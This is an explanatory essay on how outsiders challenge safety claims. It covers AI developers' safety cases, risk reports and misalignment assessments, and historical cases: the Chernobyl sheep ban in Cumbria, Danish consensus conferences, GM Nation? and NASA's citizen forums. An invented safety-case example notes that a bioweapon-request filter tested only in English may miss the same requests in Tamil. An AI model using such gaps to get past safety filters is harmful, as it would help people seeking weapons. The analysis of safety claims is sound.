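# Public challenge of AI developers' safety claims: which mechanisms change technical decisions

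## Safety claims, challenges and how a changed decision is recognised

A safety claim is a developer's statement that the risk from a system is acceptable for a stated use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have had to defend such claims for decades. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) now publish them too. Outsiders such as patients, farmers, neighbours of a plant, campaigners and scientists with no stake in the product sometimes dispute an organisation's claims. Some of these disputes have changed a design or delayed a project, but many have had no traceable effect. The difference matters for AI because developers usually decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough, and outsiders can seldom make them answer an objection.

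### What developers assert, and in which documents

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take "safe enough" to mean that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which is a weaker claim than that it is harmless. In a sample argument, they define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, summarised its findings in words in its first risk report, from February 2026, rating four kinds of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

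Such claims appear in several documents, and a developer can easily dismiss an objection to the wrong one. The most general is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards across all its frontier models. When Buhl and colleagues were writing, sixteen companies had promised to publish one and four had done so. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

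A safety framework may commit its developer to less than a quick reading suggests. A table in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two sets of measures for each dangerous capability: the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

A system card is the test report that a developer issues with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports pre-release tests, including tests for help with chemical and biological weapons and for misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its makers did not intend). It concludes overall that Opus 4.8 does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Anyone who doubts that this makes the release safe therefore has to examine Anthropic's conclusions about that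 more capable model.

That wider assessment belongs in a risk report, where a developer sets out the risk from its models and explains its reasoning. Anthropic's policy is to publish one every three to six months. The report covers safeguards as well as models, including some models that only staff use, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing it kept the company in a position to do useful things. By August, the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability.

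Under the framework, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Both must approve the report only when the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

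A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and someone with authority uses it to make a decision. The case must show that the developer followed its own framework and, as Buhl and colleagues point out, also explain why a model that stays within that framework poses no unacceptable risk.

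Few AI documents are called safety cases, but some closely resemble them. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) consists largely of eight numbered claims, several with numbered sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. It is less clear that such documents deserve the trust engineers place in safety cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers tend to test a finished model and then argue from the absence of bad results, whereas aircraft engines are approved on the basis of design decisions made throughout their development. They warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion already reached. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, even in older industries.

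### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues list four components: the objective, the argument, the evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader should presume the system unsafe until the case shows otherwise. Safety engineers also use the word defeater for a specific reason to doubt a step. An invented example, much shorter than any real one:

- Claim: public access to model M gives nobody significant help in making a biological weapon.
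- Argument: M could help, but a filter blocks such requests before M replies.
- Evidence: fifty paid testers spent 100 hours each trying to get past the filter, and all failed.
- Defeater: the testers wrote only in English, and the filter may miss the same requests in Tamil.

The defeater undermines the inference from "these testers failed" to "the filter blocks such requests", but not the evidence itself. The developer could run the test again in Tamil, retrain the filter or limit the release to English. Each of these is a technical decision, meaning a choice about a design, test, limit, method, release or site that rests on engineering or scientific judgement.

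Real safety cases branch, with several sub-claims supporting one main claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the claim that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" rests on two sub-claims. The first is that the system would give no real help to people who carry out conventional cyberattacks, and the second is that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Each sub-claim needs its own support, and so on down to test results.

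Barrett and colleagues also calculated how doubt accumulates in a fragment of that case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They treated the components as independent. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. If an objection cut confidence in one component to 80% and left the others unchanged, confidence in the fragment would fall to about 77%. An outsider can therefore seriously weaken a safety case without refuting all of it. The calculation overstates the effect for some cases, because a claim with several separate lines of support can survive the loss of one, and Barrett and colleagues found that credible numbers were hard to obtain.

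A defeater also does not necessarily invalidate the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked safety case. One is that two claims rest on the same indirect method of testing, so neither independently checks the other. Another is that long use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The table marks this doubt as open and not resolvable by further evidence. The accompanying text treats an open defeater as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument at that point, not that it has failed.

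### Facts, assumptions and acceptable risk

An outsider can dispute the facts in a safety case, the assumptions that connect those facts to the claim, or the amount of risk the developer treats as acceptable. Each kind of dispute requires different knowledge.

Checking the facts in a safety claim, such as whether all fifty testers failed or whether the filter was running for every user, may take technical skill, but more often the obstacle is access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from Anthropic's August risk report, which said the filters had been off for those exchanges for eleven months. It is easy to see why that matters, but hardly anyone outside the company could have found it out, and the public learned of it because Anthropic published it. The company's framework also allows it to redact confidential passages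 before publication to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. Anthropic undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists, so readers can at least see where they are unable to check further.

Assumptions are harder to see, because a developer may never state them. In the invented case, the assumption is that fifty testers with 100 hours each are a fair stand-in for a determined attacker with a year to spare. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because wide use of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had produced no warning signs. That reasoning works only if the two models are alike in the relevant ways. Anthropic acknowledged this and added that it could not use the same argument for all its future models. One of the eight claims in the August report is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company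 has considered the ways of causing catastrophe that matter.

Judging how similar two models are takes training in machine learning, but much of the expertise needed to judge whether a list of dangers is complete may lie outside that field. A Tamil speaker with no technical background could have raised the defeater above, and a contractor knows which safety rules people skip when a deadline is close. Barrett and colleagues think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and they recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

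Reviewers can also dispute a step in a developer's safety argument and still accept its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

How much risk is acceptable is a question of values. Experts can estimate the size of a risk and the cost of reducing it, but they have no special authority over whether other people should bear it. Suppose everyone agreed that a model carried a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths. They could still disagree about whether its benefits were worth that risk, who would receive those benefits, and whether the company that profits should decide. People need a plain account of the risk to take part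 in that argument, but they don't need technical training. A developer who holds the deficit model, the view that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge, will tend to respond with more explanation, which doesn't address a disagreement about values. Anthropic writes in its framework that third parties would probably be the best judges of which safety arguments are adequate.

A claim's wording can hide one kind of dispute inside another. Someone had to decide how much help counts as "significant help" in the invented claim, even though the phrase sounds technical.

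### Who does the challenging

Writers use "public challenge" for the work of four different kinds of people. One is the general public in the strict sense, meaning people with no special stake in the technology and no expertise in it. They sit on citizens' panels chosen by lot or answer open consultations. Their standing is strongest on the question of what risk is acceptable, but they usually have little time and no access to confidential evidence.

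Affected groups, such as patients in a drug trial, residents of a flood plain or workers who have to use an AI system, bear the consequences directly. They often know things about daily use or local conditions that the developer's assumptions leave out. Their interests can also differ from the wider public's, so a change that satisfies them may not be one the public would choose.

Campaign organisations have staff and can pursue a settled aim for years. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a statement that their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led on the risks of Anthropic's AI development. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's stock market debut, and has more than 1,000 signatories. A campaign may represent much of the public or very few people, and the number of signatures does not show which.

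Independent experts examine the evidence on behalf of members of the public who cannot. Anthropic's framework requires its external reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, incentives to be candid and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic picks them after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. These reviewers can test facts and assumptions better than anyone else outside the company, but their opinion on how much risk is acceptable counts for no more than a layperson's.

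One person can have more than one role. The Nobel laureates who signed the November statement publicly supported a campaign, which is different from checking the evidence in a risk report.

### A scale of effects and a test of cause

Challenges differ so much in form that only their effects allow a comparison. The scale has four levels:

- 0: no traceable effect.
- 1: new evidence or disclosure, as when a company publishes test results that it had withheld.
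- 2: a revised argument, method or limit.
- 3: a design, release or project that the decider alters, delays or stops.

Levels 2 and 3 are changes in a technical decision. Level 1 may help bring about such a change, or may leave everybody better informed without changing the decision. A higher level means that an effect reached further, not that it was better, since a campaign can stop a sound project and a disclosure can show that the developer was right.

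Placing a case on the scale requires evidence that a decision changed and that the challenge caused the change. This means establishing what the decider planned before the challenge, what changed afterwards, and whether the decider or an independent evaluator credits the challenge. Without that credit, a change that only happened to follow the challenge can be mistaken for one it caused. The decider's account also needs to be treated with some care, because a company may like to appear responsive or may dislike appearing to have given way. The test will also miss some real influence, since a developer that fixes a weakness because it expects criticism leaves no trace of that reason.

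A small change can pass the test easily. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, defined one threshold by whether AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. It could mean a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities advance or a doubling in researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. Version 3.1, from April, specified the first meaning, and Anthropic (2026) credits readers on the policy's web page with noticing the problem. The earlier text, the later text and the acknowledgement are all public, so the change counts as level 2. It sits at the bottom of that level because Anthropic says the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

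A much larger change can fail this test. On 30 November 2026, twelve days after the campaign statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) placed the announcement in the context of mounting criticism from the AI safety community. A project delay is a level 3 event, and the timing suggests that the critics may well have influenced Amodei. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported his reason as a wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and he said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. The campaign statement therefore stays at 0 unless he or an independent evaluator credits the critics.

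## The Cumbrian sheep farmers and the deficit model

After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, disputed what government scientists told them about radioactivity in their sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers at length, and his account has become the standard case of lay people who knew something the experts did not. His paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) gives the farmers' side more fully than the scientists', but the main events are not in dispute.

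### The three-week ban

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the agriculture minister banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including part of Cumbria. According to the Food Standards Agency, which later ran the controls, the limit for sheep meat was 1,000 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Officials were confident that lamb would fall below the limit in about three weeks. Farmers could accept a ban that short, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August.

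When the three weeks were up, the government extended the ban indefinitely, over a smaller area. This threatened to ruin the farms, which have little valley grass and have to sell their lambs before it runs out. The government allowed farmers to sell contaminated lambs if they were marked to bar slaughter until their caesium levels fell, but buyers would pay very little for marked sheep. Lowland farmers bought them, grazed them on cleaner pasture until their levels fell, and resold them at a good profit. Scientists still expected levels to fall soon on the hill farms and advised the farmers there to wait. Levels stayed high, and the farmers who had waited lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

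The forecast rested on observations of alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plants cannot take it up, and sheep would have eaten only the caesium that the rain had left on the grass. But the fells, the open hills where the sheep graze, have acid peat soil. Caesium stays mobile in peat, so roots drew it back into the vegetation and the sheep kept eating it. Scientists had studied processes such as erosion in peat, but not the chemical movement of caesium, and they took up to two years to find the mistake. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known at the time how caesium behaves in peat, and that the government had ignored their warnings.

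The Food Standards Agency says the original restrictions covered 9,800 UK holdings and more than 4 million sheep, while Wynne counts just over 4,000 British farms. The number of restricted farms in Cumbria fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, then barely changed for years. The agency lifted the last controls, on eight farms in Cumbria and 327 in North Wales, on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the start of a ban that was meant to last three weeks.

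### What the farmers knew, and what it changed

The farmers' clearest objection was to an experiment testing whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of the grass. Scientists spread different amounts of bentonite on plots of fellside, fenced sheep in on each plot and planned to compare their readings with those of sheep on untreated ground. The farmers told them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

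Much of the official advice was no better informed. Scientists recommended keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another farmer, who had never known sheep to show any interest in straw, heard an official suggest it as feed. Farmers also watched the monitoring up close. One recalled a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the person monitoring them measured them again. Readings could vary because the counter has to stay pressed against the sheep, which jump about. Officials conveyed none of this uncertainty in their statements.

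The most bitter disagreement was over where the caesium came from. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, the nearby nuclear reprocessing plant, where a reactor had burned for days in 1957 amid much official secrecy. Scientists ruled this out by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays far faster than caesium-137, so old material from Sellafield should contain about ten parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, and fresh fallout from Chernobyl about two to one. The scientists said the ratio they found identified Chernobyl as the source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had asked the agriculture ministry for measurements taken on the fells before 1986. It referred them first to a document that held only later data, and then to figures for the lowland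 coast.

This case scores 0 on the scale of effects. Officials extended the ban because the lambs were still contaminated. They gave up the bentonite trial because it failed, and Wynne reports no sign that anyone had listened to the warning. The admission about the caesium's origin would count as level 1 if the farmers' request had prompted it, but Wynne's account does not connect the two. The controls ended after a review of the evidence and a 12-week public consultation, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*, which do not credit the farmers' early objections. The farmers had raised a specific, correct and easily tested objection with the right people in good time, but those people were not obliged to reply, and the objection had no traceable effect on the technical decision it concerned.

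### The deficit model and its critics

An expert in this position may be tempted to conclude that the other side has not understood. The deficit model explains public resistance to technologies such as nuclear power in the same way. In Britain, the model is usually associated with the Royal Society's 1985 report on the public understanding of science, which recommended, among other things, that no pupil should drop either arts or science entirely, even after 16. Wynne thinks the report reflected a broad anxiety among scientists and policymakers that the public could not, or would not, take in correct messages about risk.

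Fifteen years later the official view had shifted. In 2000 the House of Lords science committee opened a report by acknowledging that BSE, or mad cow disease, had damaged public confidence in scientific advice to government. The committee described a "crisis of trust" and wanted direct dialogue with the public to become a normal part of making science-based policy. Times Higher Education greeted the report as the end of the deficit model, and the same change of mood brought support for deliberative exercises with citizens. But in 2020, Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report* quoted experts who said the committee's recommendations were still being ignored.

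The critique draws on interviews with Cumbrian sheep farmers. When asked why they doubted the caesium fingerprint, many farmers began talking about the 1957 fire. The researchers at first thought they were changing the subject, then realised that this was their answer. The farmers could not check the claim themselves, so they judged it by the record of the institutions that made it. Wynne lists seven questions that people reasonably ask of expert knowledge: whether its predictions come true; whether its claims take account of what others know; whether its methods do; whether it comes in a form they recognise, with a believable degree of certainty; whether the scientists accept criticism; whom the scientists work for and how they have behaved before; and which related experiences the official account has left out.

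The government's scientists did badly on nearly all of these. They had confidently announced first that there would be no effects and then that the effects would be brief, and they had not admitted their mistakes. A farmers' union representative told the researchers, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

Wynne goes further and explains the whole conflict as two groups defending their social identities. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubts this explanation. The practical part of his critique does not depend on it, because a farmer who has seen two forecasts fail has a reason to discount the third. But one set of interviews cannot show how common such reasoning is, or how much ignorance contributes to distrust elsewhere.

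### What the surveys show

The deficit model implies that people who know more about science will view it more favourably. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested this on 193 national survey samples from 40 countries, collected between 1989 and 2004. The surveys measured knowledge with quiz items, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and asked for opinions on science in general or on particular technologies. For each pairing of a knowledge scale with an attitude scale, the researchers estimated how strongly knowledge predicted attitude among people of the same age, sex and education, then pooled the 499 estimates.

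The average was 0.08. That means that a person who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz was, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. The relationship is real but small, and it depends heavily on the subject:

| Knowledge tested | Attitude towards | Estimated relationship |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | about 0 |
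| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | about 0.07 |
| General science | Environmental science | slightly negative |

The third figure, the sum of the coefficients that Allum and colleagues report, suggests that knowledge matters more when it relates to the technology in question. Differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the estimates. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which used a much wider survey from 2018, similarly found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

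None of this establishes that knowledge causes approval. People who already like science may learn more about it, and Allum and colleagues deliberately make no causal claim. But the results do count against treating the deficit model as simply false. Patrick Sturgis and Nick Allum had made that argument in 2004, when they complained that one camp relied on surveys and the other on case studies. They tested both views together using the 1996 British Social Attitudes Survey, and included what people knew about the politics, economics and regulation of science. Scientific knowledge clearly mattered, but its effect depended on this knowledge of the setting. *Attitudes to biotechnology*, which models what public opinion would be if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people, similarly finds that knowledge plays an important part, but that the direction and strength of its effect vary with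 the application and with people's social position.

### Which outsiders are experts

In the best-known reply to the critique, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) agree that the scientists should have listened to the farmers but dispute the reason. They argue that the farmers were uncertified specialists rather than lay people, as expert in hill sheep as any ecologist was in caesium. In their view, the case therefore shows two groups of experts failing to combine what they knew, and doesn't support the idea that the general public has expertise. They add that sociologists had shown that technical decisions need more than the accredited experts, but had never said how far participation should extend.

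Collins and Evans base their answer on a distinction between two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to add something to a field, and interactional expertise is enough to hold a useful conversation with those who work in it. The farmers had contributory expertise in sheep and fells but lacked interactional expertise in radiation science. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise to learn from the farmers, but either did not acquire it or did not use it. Collins and Evans suggest that an intermediary, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, might have put the farmers' case in terms the ministry would have found harder to dismiss.

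They use a thought experiment to separate expertise from the right to a say. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would own the sheep and have a legitimate interest in any decision about them, but would know nothing that could improve the bentonite trial.

The same reasoning sometimes calls for less public involvement. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone who wasn't convinced by this never would be. Other specialists noticed that the board had removed the wagon's wheels, which might have dug into the ground and worsened the impact, and that there were no rails beyond the point of collision that could have pierced the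 flask. A lay audience could not have known that these details mattered. Collins and Evans also describe campaigners who were wrong. Supporters of Laetrile promoted a sham cancer cure, and Greenpeace blocked the disposal of the Brent Spar oil platform and later admitted an error in its scientific assessment.

Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, replies that disputes of this kind are mostly about which concerns count, and that his critics were wrong to read his work as an attempt to measure lay expertise. In his view, an institution that has already defined the issue as one of risk will treat any other concern as a failure to understand the risk. That is why the deficit model keeps coming back even after people renounce it. Collins and Evans would leave such concerns to politics and the technical question to experts. Wynne doubts that the two can be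 separated so neatly, because someone has to choose which technical question to ask.

Each side is right about a different part of the Cumbrian case. The bentonite trial fits Collins and Evans's scheme well, because it had a technical flaw that people with relevant experience had spotted. Their scheme explains less about the ministry's choice of question. Officials asked when caesium in lamb would drop below the limit. The farmers also wanted to know how waiting would affect next year's lambs, and how much caesium had been on the fells before Chernobyl. Nobody needed special expertise to see that these questions deserved answers.

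### When a developer responds with more explanation

An AI developer that responds to doubt with a longer risk report or a friendlier summary assumes that the doubters lack information, which is sometimes true. But even if the whole relationship between knowledge and approval in the surveys that Allum and colleagues pooled came from knowledge increasing approval, which nobody has shown, raising everyone's quiz score by one standard deviation would improve attitudes by only 0.08 of a standard deviation. Those surveys concerned textbook facts and older technologies, so the figure for AI could well be different, but their result gives little reason to expect much from explanation alone.

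Publishing more still helps people who want to check a developer's claims. If the ministry had announced in June 1986 that its three-week estimate assumed hill soils would hold caesium as clay does, any ecologist who knew peat could have objected publicly that same week. Someone would also have had to be responsible for dealing with the objection, since the farmers explained the trouble with the fences clearly and it made no difference. Doubts about a developer's honesty or competence call for different material: its earlier forecasts compared with what happened, its admitted mistakes, and evidence from the places where people use the system.

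The doubters can still be wrong. The Cumbrian farmers were right about fenced sheep and valley grass, which they dealt with every day, and right that officials had overstated the case for Chernobyl as the source of the caesium. But some of them believed that the caesium came from Sellafield and not from Chernobyl at all, and the later estimate that about half came from Chernobyl contradicts that. The secrecy over the 1957 fire gave them good reason to distrust official statements about the plant, but to work out how much of the caesium had come from there, they needed the old measurements from the fells, which the ministry either did not have or did not hand over.

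## Citizens' panels in Denmark, Britain and at NASA

The Cumbrian farmers had to press their objections on officials who had not asked for them. From the 1980s, some public bodies invited lay people to study a technology and report to the people making decisions about it. This practice, called participatory technology assessment, usually uses a citizens' panel. The panel is a small group, usually chosen by lot or for diversity, that hears from experts and deliberates. Organisers have since used similar methods for AI.

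The exercises differed in how closely they were tied to a decision. Danish panels reported to parliament through a standing public body. The British government held a national debate on a decision that also depended on field trials. NASA asked two groups of citizens about an engineering choice it was about to make.

### The Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that assesses technology for parliament and encourages public debate, held its first consensus conference in 1987. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, describes how these conferences work. The Board appoints a steering committee of people from different camps, such as an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group. It then advertises for volunteers or writes to about 2,000 people picked at random. Between 100 and 200 usually reply with a one-page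 letter about themselves. The Board picks about 15 who roughly reflect the population and have no particular knowledge of the subject or interest in it.

The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members discuss a background paper that the steering committee has screened and begin writing the questions they want answered. The Board recruits experts to fit those questions, which gives the panel some influence over who gives evidence. The conference lasts four days and takes place in the parliament building, with journalists and members of parliament in the audience. Each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes on the first day, and the panel cross-examines them on the second. The panel then writes its report with secretarial and editing help, but keeps full control of the content. On the last day, the experts may correct clear factual errors but nothing else, and the panel presents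 its report to the press.

The reports are 15 to 30 pages long and can contain fairly fine distinctions. In 1992, a panel on genetically engineered animals feared that they might out-compete native species if released into the wild, but saw no appreciable ecological hazard in modified cows in a fenced field.

Sclove writes that the conferences are not meant to affect policy directly but that some did. He credits those of the late 1980s with influencing parliament to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and to prohibit food irradiation except for dry spices. The dry-spice exception is so specific that its origin should be easy to trace by comparing the panel's report with the law and its earlier drafts. Sclove does not make this comparison. He also advocates the method, and his report proposes a network to bring it to the United States. Food irradiation therefore stays at 0 on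 the scale of effects until someone documents the link.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the 1987 conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Board timed it to coincide with a parliamentary debate on the subject. Levidow (2009) reports in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* that parliament accepted a key recommendation and voted to exclude animals from the national research programme on gene technology for 1987–1990. Levidow thinks that such exercises across Europe mostly protected agricultural biotechnology from challenge, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate this one's effect. On his account, the conference reaches level 3 because parliament altered a research programme.

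That classification is provisional, because Levidow does not say whether the programme would otherwise have paid for work on animals. Parliament also had a "green" majority, which in 1986 had already banned the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences, so many members may have needed little persuading.

The panel was also only one of many influences on them. Parliament paid for an information campaign and reserved some of the money for trade unions and environmental groups. One of these groups, NOAH, the Danish affiliate of Friends of the Earth, organised ten public conferences. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings. Levidow thinks the consensus conference had its deeper effect through this wider debate. Members of parliament's environment committee, often using questions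 from campaigners, pressed regulators on how modified crops would affect herbicide use and farming in general. Danish officials then argued for the same broad criteria at EU level, where the dominant member states had largely taken the benefits for granted. This looks like real influence on how a regulator judges a technology, but it is very hard to say how much of it came from one panel.

By 1999 a new panel was asking for an evaluation of ethical aspects and for measures to stop modified products "becoming controlled by monopolistic companies". Regulators could not easily meet either demand because EU legislation had little room for them. In Levidow's reading, such demands ended up as stricter controls on physical and biological risks.

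Danish politicians seem to have liked the conferences. In research published in 1998, Joss surveyed members of parliament by post and interviewed some at length. He concluded that participation helps elected institutions to assess technology but cannot replace their own assessment, and that it is more likely to be effective where civil society is strong and articulate. Sclove adds that the members were generally appreciative, and that several eagerly pulled conference reports off their office shelves to show the interviewer. This is decent evidence that they kept and valued the reports, but little evidence of whether any of them voted differently.

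### GM Nation?

Britain borrowed the Danish format in November 1994 for a conference on plant biotechnology. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* describes a panel of 16, including an airline pilot, a retired engineer, a road sweeper and a student taking A-levels. Nine years later the government tried a much larger exercise. Genetically modified crops had become bitterly controversial, and ministers had to decide whether farmers could grow them commercially.

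The debate, called GM Nation?, ran for about six weeks in June and July 2003 under a steering board at arm's length from ministers. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 questionnaires were returned, and most respondents opposed GM crops. The organisers expected committed people to dominate the open events, so they also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement in the issue to closed discussion groups that met twice. The government had promised to publish a reply.

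An independent evaluation team led by Tom Horlick-Jones doubted that the open meetings represented national opinion. Participants had chosen to attend, and the team's national survey the same summer found far more ambivalence. The debate also closed a few days before the government's scientific review appeared and about three months before the results of large farm trials, so participants argued about environmental effects without the main evidence on them. The team had mixed views on how the debate was framed. The organisers had let members of the public set out the issues in preparatory workshops, but much of what those people raised was left out of the material for the meetings.

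The government replied in March 2004. It saw no scientific case for a blanket ban, accepted one modified maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the modified beet and oilseed rape grown in the trials. These decisions followed the trial results, in which researchers found fewer weeds and insects in fields of modified beet and rape than in conventional fields, and broadly the reverse for maize. Most objections in the public debate, GM Nation?, applied to modified crops in general and gave no reason to treat maize differently from beet. The debate therefore scores 0 on the crop decisions, although the government did answer it. No British farmer grew the maize commercially, because its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions.

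### NASA's two ways to fetch an asteroid

In 2013 NASA announced the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts would visit it. By 2014 its engineers were working on two ways to do this:

- Option A: a robotic spacecraft would enclose a whole asteroid, about 10 metres across, in an inflatable bag.
- Option B: the spacecraft would land on an asteroid more than 100 metres across and use robotic arms to take a boulder of one to three metres from its surface.

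Option A could return a bigger sample, but NASA could not be sure of the asteroid's size or composition before the spacecraft arrived. Option B gave NASA more control over what it brought back, but the boulder might be difficult to lift off the surface. Both would develop solar-electric propulsion, the mission's primary goal, and both had some use in planetary defence, the protection of Earth from asteroids. A spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid for long enough acts as a "gravity tractor", slowly pulling it off course by gravity, and the added mass of a boulder on board strengthens that pull.

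In *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues considered this choice a good subject for lay deliberation because it depended partly on values, such as how to weigh a larger sample against technology for a later trip to Mars. They belonged to ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers that Sclove had proposed.

In November 2014 ECAST held one-day forums for 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. It recruited for diversity and limited the number of space enthusiasts and aerospace professionals, whose views NASA already knew. Participants sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator, watched short videos and could ask NASA experts questions. After two 90-minute sessions on detecting and deflecting dangerous asteroids, they spent an hour on the two options.

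Of the 179 people who voted individually, 76% preferred option B. The majority was much larger in Boston (91%) than in Phoenix (62%). Among the 27 tables, 21 chose B, four chose A, and two reached no agreement because their members thought exploration should be left to private industry. The researchers also searched the written explanations for recurring reasons:

| Reason given | Mentions | Preferred option among those who gave it |
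|---|---|---|
| Going to Mars | 31 | B (100%) |
| Gravity tractor | 24 | B (100%) |
| Planetary defence | 21 | B (95%) |
| Asteroid sample | 18 | A (61%) |
| Mining | 15 | B (67%) |
| Collecting space junk | 8 | A (75%) |

ECAST sent NASA an interim report on 1 December, and nine days later NASA analysts briefed the managers working on the choice. Robert Lightfoot, the associate administrator, was due to decide on 16 December but asked for more time. On 25 March 2015 he announced option B. ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), published by the university that led the project, called this "the same mission that forum participants favored by a wide margin".

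### Whether the forums influenced NASA

When Lightfoot announced the decision, his main reason, according to SpaceNews, was that option B offered more choice of what to bring back, because a large asteroid has many boulders on it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Chooses Plucky Option B for Asteroid Redirect Mission* adds that he mentioned a demonstration relevant to planetary defence and technology more useful for reaching Mars. Participants had also given the last two reasons. But NASA had helped to prepare the briefing material, which described option B as better for planetary defence, so the reasons would probably have overlapped even if Lightfoot had never seen the forum results.

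Two of his remarks suggest that he preferred option B, but both came after the briefing on the forums, so they can't show what he thought beforehand. In December he called option B more intriguing as a way of advancing future technologies, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA Delays Asteroid Redirect Mission Concept Selection until 2015* (2014). The Space Review's *Deferred decision* quotes him from the same period as looking for "extensibility to a Martian mission".

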